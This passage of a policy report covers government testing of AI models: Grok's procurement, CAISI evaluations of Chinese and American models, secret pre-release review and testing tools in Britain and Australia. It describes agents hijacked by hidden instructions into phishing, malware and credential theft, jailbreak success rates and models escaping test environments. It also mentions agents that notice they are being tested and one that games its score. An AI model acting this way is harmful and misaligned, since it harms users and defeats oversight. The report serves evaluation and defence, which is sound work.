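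### The Grok case, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 Grok made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a code change.

GSA was already interested in Grok by then. FedScoop found an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website with the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The evidence for what followed is weaker. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, Wired reported that a purchasing deal had fallen through, and two of its anonymous sources believed Grok's antisemitic remarks were the reason. USAi opened in August without Grok. GSA said on the record that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

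On 25 September 2025, GSA announced a deal that let agencies buy Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents until March 2027. The evidence that Grok had passed its tests came from an unnamed GSA official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias, tried to reproduce the July behaviour and looked for its cause. The office of the chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. FedScoop reported no scores, and Grok was still not available on USAi.

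In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Branch (2025) set out Public Citizen's case. The consumer advocacy group had joined others in asking OMB to suspend Grok and release any safety tests behind the decision. He pointed out that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic replies were the type of behaviour the president's order on neutrality was meant to avoid.

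Branch's demand for publication is reasonable, but his legal argument is weaker. He wrote that OMB's rules oblige agencies to stop using any AI that cannot meet the government's standards, but that obligation covers only high-impact uses, and using Grok to summarise a press release is not one. The neutrality rules that OMB issued six weeks later gave critics a stronger argument, since they cover any language model an agency buys. However, those rules provide for ending a contract when the supplier refuses to correct a problem, which gives xAI a chance to fix Grok first.

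A second scandal followed in early 2026, when Grok generated sexualised images of women and children. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that the company fixes such faults immediately when users trick the system. Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* argues that agencies should at least pause its use while they review the evidence, as they would with any supplier whose product had changed for the worse. If the government version cannot make images, agencies would not face this fault, but it would still be evidence about how carefully xAI tests its products.

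Soon afterwards the first detailed reports of doubts inside the government appeared in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Most of the following came from people the newspaper did not name:

- A GSA team had circulated a report to senior officials that described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".
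- GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns, although officials had received instructions to put xAI's logo on the site.
- The National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok in a classified review in November 2024 that it did not find with other models, including Claude.
- Recent tests had found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning.

Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had evaluated xAI's models rigorously and followed its established procedures. xAI did not respond to the newspaper. The Pentagon said it was looking forward to putting Grok on its own AI platform.

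The internal report and the September 2025 finding could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Grok 4 might meet the safety team's guidelines when it runs with a careful system prompt and filters, but comply with almost any request when it runs without them. The two assessments may also have covered different versions. GSA could settle the question by publishing the failure rates for each version and each system prompt.

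It is also unclear how much worse Grok is than its rivals. In November 2026 GAO found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This weakens the case for treating Grok as the only dangerous product, at least for that kind of request, but has little bearing on the original complaints about antisemitism and political slant.

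Branch responds to such comparisons by arguing that faults in other models do not excuse Grok's. He is right about minimum standards, since an agency should reject every model that falls below them. But comparisons matter when several models meet the minimum and an agency has to pick one, or when none do and it has to decide which risks it can control by other means.

The purchasing agreement for Grok runs until March 2027, but Grok was still missing from USAi in early 2026, when the platform offered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk shared a post announcing that Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new government AI website. Because the supplier's owner shared it, the post is weak evidence of what Grok does there, and it doesn't show what tests were done first.

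### Why a purchasing agreement is not a test result

Much of the confusion about Grok came from treating separate approvals as one. GSA's purchasing agreement set the price and terms on which agencies could buy Grok, but did not require any agency to buy it.

Under FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, reviewers separately check whether a service protects the data that agencies put into it. A chatbot could protect that data and still give antisemitic answers. The September 2025 agreement offered agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that met FedRAMP requirements, which suggests that the 42-cent product did not yet meet them.

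A behavioural test, such as GSA's three evaluations, examines a model's outputs and actions. Grok apparently passed one such test in September 2025 but remained off USAi, and GSA has never fully explained why.

Agencies can also gain or lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to these checks. In March 2026, FedScoop described a government-wide ban on Anthropic that followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon. FedScoop noted that by late October GSA had expanded its discount agreement with the company.

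None of this validates a model for a particular job. GSA officials have given different accounts of what agencies must still do. Shive said in 2025 that users must vet and validate what they buy, but Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said in October 2026 that GSA handles the purchasing and testing so that agencies can "just rapidly turn the key". Palmer's approach is reasonable for summarising meeting notes, where general tests cover most of the risk and staff can spot mistakes. An agency that wants a model to help decide benefit claims still has to test it on benefit claims, because OMB's rules for high-impact AI require testing that reflects real use.

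### The agreement with CAISI

In March 2026 GSA asked NIST's CAISI to help fill some of these gaps. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will develop methods to evaluate performance and security in the work federal staff do on USAi. The two agencies also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools to measure performance afterwards. GSA added that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and promised checklists that other agencies could adopt.

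The announcement named no finished guideline, checklist or tool. In October 2026 Palmer said he was working on standardising telemetry, the automatic records of how a system performs and how people use it. This is a useful preliminary step, because agencies need records in a common format before they can compare results.

Measurement after deployment would be especially valuable when a supplier replaces a model, but small agencies will struggle to do it alone. Suppose an update doubles an assistant's error rate from 2% to 4%. An agency that checks 100 answers before the update and 100 after it would expect to find about two errors before and four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, it would have to check about 1,100 answers each time.

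Twelve agencies could do that together by marking about 100 answers each, if they used the same model for similar work and pooled their results. GSA keeps agencies' usage data separate, so the pooling can't be automatic, but agencies could share how many answers they marked and how many errors they found without revealing any documents. CAISI could help by writing a common definition of an error.

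Agencies would also have to start sharing what they learn from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged them to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases, and OMB had already told them to share such knowledge through an online repository that GSA developed. FedScoop reported that officials at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect any.

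## US government tests of frontier models before public release

Agencies could also learn from tests that other officials run before a model goes on sale. NIST's CAISI, which is helping GSA with its methods, runs such tests on frontier models. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security.

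CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities and for security weaknesses, and the two kinds of results matter to an agency in different ways. A benefits office that wants an assistant to read claimants' emails, for example, would need the security results, because an email might hijack the assistant and make it send other people's files to a stranger. The model's ability to help design a nerve agent would matter little to the office, because its staff won't ask for that. Neither kind of test would show whether the assistant applies the benefit rules correctly.

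### The comparison of DeepSeek with American models

CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. CAISI tested them after their release, but the results show how it measures security.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: Opus 4 from Anthropic, and gpt-oss, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

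To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary jobs in a simulated environment and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. A buyer would also need the underlying rates, since a 12-fold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The benefits office would need a very good reason to accept even the lower rates.

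CAISI tested whether models would comply with openly harmful requests when it used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its own restrictions. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, while the American models responded to 8%. For most agencies, this gap matters less than the hijacking result, because an employee who wants to write malware can use a free model at home. It matters more for a public chatbot, because users might publish whatever they get it to write.

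Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI said the results were preliminary and that it was not endorsing any model, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST of a trick. He objected that the report implied espionage, and that using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, is different from running a downloaded copy. He has a point about data, since CAISI's security tests measure how a model behaves and are not evidence about what DeepSeek does with prompts. But a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email will do so on any server, so his objection doesn't affect the hijacking result.

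Filters could also distort the comparison. A company that sells a model as a service usually adds filters that catch bad requests and replies, but a downloaded model comes without them. If CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025, as it did in 2026, part of the gap between 94% and 8% may be due to filters on the American models. An agency could add its own filters to DeepSeek's model. The American group included one open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the group average doesn't show its individual result.

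Critics might also doubt CAISI's neutrality, because part of its job is to help ensure that the US dominates international standards. The best evidence against bias is that its 2026 reports included several findings that favoured Chinese models.

### What CAISI found in 2026

In 2025, CAISI reported that an American model could match the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that the model was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

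To compare abilities, CAISI adapted a method from exam statistics. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

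CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks without regard to the results.

Contamination may not explain the disagreement, even though V4 Pro scored 74% on a public set of programming problems and only 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. The American GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder. The single figure of eight months also leaves out a lot of variation. V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on mathematics but much worse on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

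In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in a mock office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and tested that attack again on a separate set. The second test matters because luck probably accounts for some of the best attack's first score.

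None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test. CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models, whose parameters are not public. The tailored attacks were tested with only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

Tailored attacks can greatly change a test's result. In an earlier test, NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks written specifically for it succeeded far more often than the known ones. An agency should therefore ask who designed the attacks before it relies on a test in which none succeeded.

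GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software. The safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what it would produce. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its tendency to refuse, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

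To measure the abilities of several American models, CAISI tested versions without the suppliers' outer filters, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. To measure security, it tested the versions on public sale, with the filters on. An agency should therefore treat these models' ability and security scores as results for two different products, only the second of which is on general sale. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's service might behave differently.

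For most agencies, a test of a model's hacking ability is mainly a warning about what attackers will soon have. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

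Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-run ministry. But many town councils may have small, weakly defended networks, and the two institutes concluded that the model could attack such networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more pessimistic about Chinese models in a joint report in November, warning that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. TrojAI's mixed results make this claim hard to disprove. CAISI's remit includes looking for backdoors, but none of these published results could rule one out in either Chinese or American models, although American suppliers are easier to sue.

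### Agreements with the companies

CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release, because the model is not available to download. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships. The government already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

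Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Refusals can otherwise hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, it will score 6% and look harmless, but an attacker who gets around the refusals could use it to complete 60% of the tasks.

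The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from several agencies can take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing lets a weapons specialist judge whether an answer is dangerous without having to tell the company why.

Agencies benefit indirectly when a company fixes a weakness that CAISI has found, but they can rarely read CAISI's test results. NIST's list of recent CAISI publications includes evaluations of several Chinese models and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. American models appear in the published evaluations mainly for comparison. Federal buyers can therefore learn more from CAISI about models the government is unlikely to buy than about the models it uses every day.

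Even full access to the results would not give an agency all the information it needs. The model it rents may differ from the version CAISI tested months earlier. CAISI also concentrates on national security, so its agreement with xAI was unlikely to help GSA decide whether Grok produces hateful replies too often.

### DualChem and questions with two uses

CAISI also works with outside companies that build tests. In October 2026 one of them, Scale AI, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

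Earlier benchmarks focused on explicitly harmful requests, but DualChem's 600 questions could be asked for good or bad purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag, a research lead at Scale, gives the example of someone who asks how to synthesise a protein and might use the process to make a useful or harmful substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale withholds the questions to prevent contamination.

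Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. High accuracy also carries a risk, because correct answers can help someone trying to poison people as much as they help a chemist.

Sehwag said the most surprising finding was that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. She had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and low benefit, but they did not. For example, if a model rated 200 of the 600 questions as risky and answered 180 of those and 360 of the other 400, it would have answered 90% of each group. Its judgement of risk would have made no difference to how often it answered.

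An agency therefore should not assume that a model will decline a request just because it can explain the dangers. A separate filter could ask the model to rate how dangerous each question is and block those with high ratings. But the model's ratings differed significantly from experts' ratings, so such a filter would make a lot of mistakes.

Answering a risky question is not always a failure. A government laboratory that tests for pesticides needs answers to many questions that a poisoner might also ask, and a model that refused them all would be useless to it. Scale has a commercial interest in more such tests. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the test in any field the government cares about.

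DualChem also provides only indirect evidence of uplift, which is the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. A more direct test would give a chemistry task to two groups of novices, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. CAISSI has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

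The benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public would presumably get the model after these partners do.

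Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests. CAISI and its British counterpart published preliminary results for Kimi K3 a week after its release, while the fuller report on GLM-5.2 took at least three weeks. But thirty days may be too short to investigate a dangerous ability that nobody expected. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria cover too few models.

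The order rules out creating a mandatory licence or permit. But the law firm Ropes & Gray says voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, so companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Separately, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

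Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The memorandum also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, so a model could pass through the review promptly and still be too unreliable for an intelligence analyst to use.

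### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework around the August deadline but, according to CBS News (2026), had still not published it on 10 September. By then, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the framework (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

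The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's website. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quoted the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

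In September, during the lawsuit, the government handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework, its legal authority and the documents that identify the trusted partners.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in those categories, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this was despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

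The government claimed three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged government documents such as drafts and legal advice. Exemption 5 seems to fit another record on the list, a draft executive order from May, better than it fits the finished framework. The other two exemptions may still apply to the framework.

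The White House was reportedly taking closer control of CAISSI. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

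The move could speed up decisions when a company is waiting to release a model. But it would put senior testing officials under people who help set AI policy and may want a particular result. Cairncross's office refused to release the framework.

### Secrecy and outside assessors

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Published test questions could end up in models' training data, and a hacking test might describe a real flaw that nobody has fixed. If the NSA published a list of the abilities it tests for, foreign governments could learn what it fears and perhaps what it can do itself. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it.

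These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but not the whole procedure. NIST publishes its methods and every algorithm's error rates while withholding its face photographs, and Scale released overall results from DualChem without the questions. The administration could publish the rules for taking part, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and any procedure for correcting a mistake, and black out any classified details on the same pages.

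Secrecy creates problems for both developers and buyers. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. A state court or benefits office, whose staff mostly lack security clearances, cannot find out whether the government tested the model it rents or what the results were.

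Another complaint is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges models against it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and the director, who approved it, will be the official best placed to notice. The NSA may also be tempted to set it too low, because covered models give it early access to powerful hacking tools.

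The main argument for the arrangement is that few organisations know as much as the NSA about cyberattacks, and even fewer can handle the classified evidence. The director must also consult three other officials, and a wrong decision does limited damage while participation remains voluntary. This last argument will be weaker if Ropes & Gray is right that companies may come to feel obliged to join.

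Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements. One example is MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the MAITE standard. The centres would evaluate the models, and government agencies would make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services under FedRAMP. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

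The research centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, the centres Liu names already work for the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, so they would be less clearly independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking. An extra assessment would also take up some of the 30 days.

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a broader scheme in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, charge AI companies fees to fund the audits, and assign the auditors. Developers now either test their own models or choose the outside firm that does, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Having the clearinghouse assign auditors would remove much of that incentive.

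The scheme could cover more than hacking, and its auditors could publish findings that ordinary agencies could read. But developers could choose whether to pay the fees, so one that expected a bad result could stay out. Agencies could discourage that by refusing to buy frontier models that lacked an accredited audit, as long as enough suppliers took part to give agencies a choice.

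## British and Australian tools and rules for testing AI in public services

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, also provides free software for testing language models, so a council or benefits office can run its own tests. Officials in Britain and Australia have written guidance on what public bodies should test. Britain has reported in unusual detail on how it tested GOV.UK Chat, the government's question-answering assistant, so outsiders can judge how far the results influenced the assistant's launch.

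### Testing benefit rules with Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a testing tool from May 2024, divides a test into parts that testers can swap. A dataset supplies the tasks and correct answers, a solver runs the model, and a scorer grades the output. If the model uses tools, a sandbox isolates them from the tester's other computers.

Suppose a department pays a grant to people with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. A tester might write 40 questions about people who meet both conditions, only one, or neither, and people exactly on a limit. One might come from someone who earns £18,000 and has exactly £5,000 in savings. The dataset would pair that question with the correct answer, that this person does not qualify.

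The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. A longer one might add the department's instructions and the text of the rules, then tell the model to check its own answer. To find out how the department's chatbot will perform, the tester needs a solver that calls the whole chatbot, including its search and filters.

A scorer that only searched for the word "no" would wrongly accept "No problem, you qualify" when the correct answer is no. Inspect users can instead have a second language model compare each reply with the correct answer, but that model will also make some mistakes.

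This chatbot may also need to run a short program to add up a claimant's monthly earnings. The program would run in the sandbox, so a faulty or malicious command could not damage the department's files.

If the tester runs each question ten times and 380 of the 400 replies are right, the score is 95%. That could mean that every question occasionally gets a wrong answer, or that two questions get a wrong answer every time. Inspect logs every run, so the tester can check which it is. If two questions always fail and both are about people exactly on a limit, the chatbot has probably misread "below", which a clearer instruction might fix. To run the same test on another company's model, the tester only has to change the model's name in a command.

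The institute now develops Inspect with the company Meridian Labs, and its current guide lists more than 200 ready-made tests. A shared collection, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals*, began in 2024 with contributions from the institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Users who think a test is faulty can upload their logs for the maintainers to examine. The department still has to write the correct answers for a particular grant itself.

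### What several countries learned from running the same tests

Australia, the EU's AI Office and the British institute have used Inspect in joint tests run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The first two rounds were in November 2024 and February 2025, and the second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third round, which tested agents.

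The three bodies gave two open models the same hacking exercises. They agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts at each task, a limit on the amount of text and a fixed temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They then changed one setting at a time.

Even with the settings fixed, the models often got different results when they repeated a task. On the easier of two benchmarks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so in 39. Average success rates were steadier. Uncertainty about them fell over the first five attempts and changed little over the next five.

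Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, perhaps because the tools had similar functions. A higher temperature reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings caused this difference by stopping the second model from choosing very unlikely words. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore still run a model differently, so they need to publish all their settings.

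They also need to agree on what counts as success. An attacker who tries ten times needs only one attempt to work, but a claimant will usually ask a question once. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 70% of the time, ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but three in ten claimants who ask once will get a wrong one.

Singapore led the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These pass rates make the agents look somewhat more dangerous than they are, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. Each result came from a single run, and with 156 tasks the sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way.

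Two other language models and then people graded the agents. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient. Sometimes a judge model passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, which the people counted as a failure. The judge models also classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

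But the people did not always agree with each other either, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. A benefits office could do the same for claims on which its specialists disagree, and have the specialists mark a sample of the answers that a judge model has graded.

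The network is still working on common methods, and in July 2026 it issued a best practice document on automated evaluation of language models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the network's members agree that testers should evaluate whole systems as well as models, but have not settled how to do so.

### Keeping a model inside its test

AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which test environments failed to contain models, some of which reached other organisations' real systems. Governments therefore have to test their testbeds' barriers as well as the models.

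The sandbox should start with no connection to the internet or live government systems, and testers should add only the connections a particular test needs. The case files should be invented, and any passwords should work nowhere else, so that an escape would expose as little as possible. Before the first test, and after every change to the set-up, someone outside the test team should try to break the isolation. Staff need to watch the test from outside the sandbox and be able to stop it immediately. Inspect includes rules for approving an agent's use of tools, but these should supplement an external barrier, since one mistake in the test software could otherwise remove all the protection.

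Isolating agents from real systems makes a test less realistic. The agents in the fraud and privacy tests had only simulated tools, so they could not send anyone real money. However, a simulated search tool for the software site GitHub rejected commands that the real site accepts, and some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which can change how a model behaves. Testers can reduce these problems by copying real tools more closely, but they should not connect an agent to a live payment system for realism.

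The precautions can be much lighter for the grant questions, because a model that can only return text has few ways to affect anything outside the test.

### The British cross-government framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a framework for teams to decide what to test and when. Mibin Boban is head of quality engineering at the Government Digital Service and chairs the government's testing community. Testers from the Home Office, NHS England and other bodies reviewed the framework.

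It lists 21 quality attributes. Some, such as security, fairness and explainability, also appear in the American frameworks. Others are easy for data scientists to forget, such as accessibility for disabled users and how simple the system is for staff to update. Definitions differ between countries. Boban defines reliability as stable performance under varying conditions, which is close to what NIST calls robustness.

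Boban separates evaluation, which examines the model, from testing, which examines the whole system, including its data flows and user interface. For example, an evaluation might show that a model applies the £5,000 savings limit correctly, while a system test might show that the phone app cuts off the savings warning at the end of long answers. Boban also uses "testing" to mean producing evidence and "evaluation" to mean interpreting it, so a team adopting the framework should state which meaning it intends.

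The methods differ for four types of AI:

| Type | Main method | Boban's example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Try every rule, combinations of rules and cases on the limit | An income of exactly £20,000 |
| Machine learning | Measure accuracy on data kept out of training, then alter the inputs slightly | Changing a medical image's brightness by 5% should not radically change the result |
| Generative | Combine automatic scores with human judgement, and try hostile prompts | A one-sentence summary should be factual |
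| Agentic | Check that the agent achieves its real goal in varied conditions | A cleaning robot should clean, not wait by its charger because that scores well |

Many public services will mix these types. If the grant chatbot passed a claimant's figures to a conventional calculator, the team would need to test the chatbot's language and the calculator's rules separately. It would also need to test whether the chatbot passed on the right figures, because each part could work on its own and the claimant could still get the wrong result.

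Boban wants teams to repeat their tests whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes, and on a regular schedule even if nothing has. He considers the scheduled tests crucial for agents because their behaviour can change as they interact with people and other systems. A team should compare individual answers as well as total scores. If a chatbot gets 392 of 400 answers right both before and after an update, the eight wrong answers may be different and more harmful after it.

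Monitoring should also cover the staff, with a team recording how often officials overrule the AI and how quickly they can shut it down. Boban warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it, so a low rate of overruling could mean either that the AI works well or that officials aren't checking it closely.

Formal testing ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work. Teams set their own targets, and Boban describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

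### What Australia requires

Australia's rules are easier to check because the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard* divides its guidance into numbered criteria and labels each one required or recommended. Four of them, in *Statement 28*, cover safety, robustness and reliability. The examples here show how they might apply to the grant chatbot.

| Criterion | Example for the grant chatbot | Status |
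|---|---|---|
| 101: computational performance | Measure response times when thousands of people ask at once | Required |
| 102: negative testing, failure testing and fault injection | Enter a negative income or a harmful request, or disconnect the search system mid-answer | Required |
| 103: stress testing | Run it for weeks on rare family circumstances and under extreme conditions | Required |
| 104: adversarial testing | Have a red team try to extract another claimant's details | Recommended |

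Negative testing and adversarial testing overlap, because both can involve harmful inputs. But a tester can satisfy criterion 102 with a fixed list of bad inputs, while a red team changes its approach after each reply. Making red teaming optional is reasonable for an internal tool that sorts maps, since few people could attack it, but it leaves a serious gap in the testing of a public chatbot, which anyone can attack.

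An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, but the Digital Transformation Agency places accountability on "agencies that adopt the standard", and the standard is only guidance for pilots and early experiments. It covers products from outside suppliers, including public tools such as ChatGPT. Although an agency cannot inject a fault into OpenAI's servers, it can test what its own staff and software do when the service stops responding.

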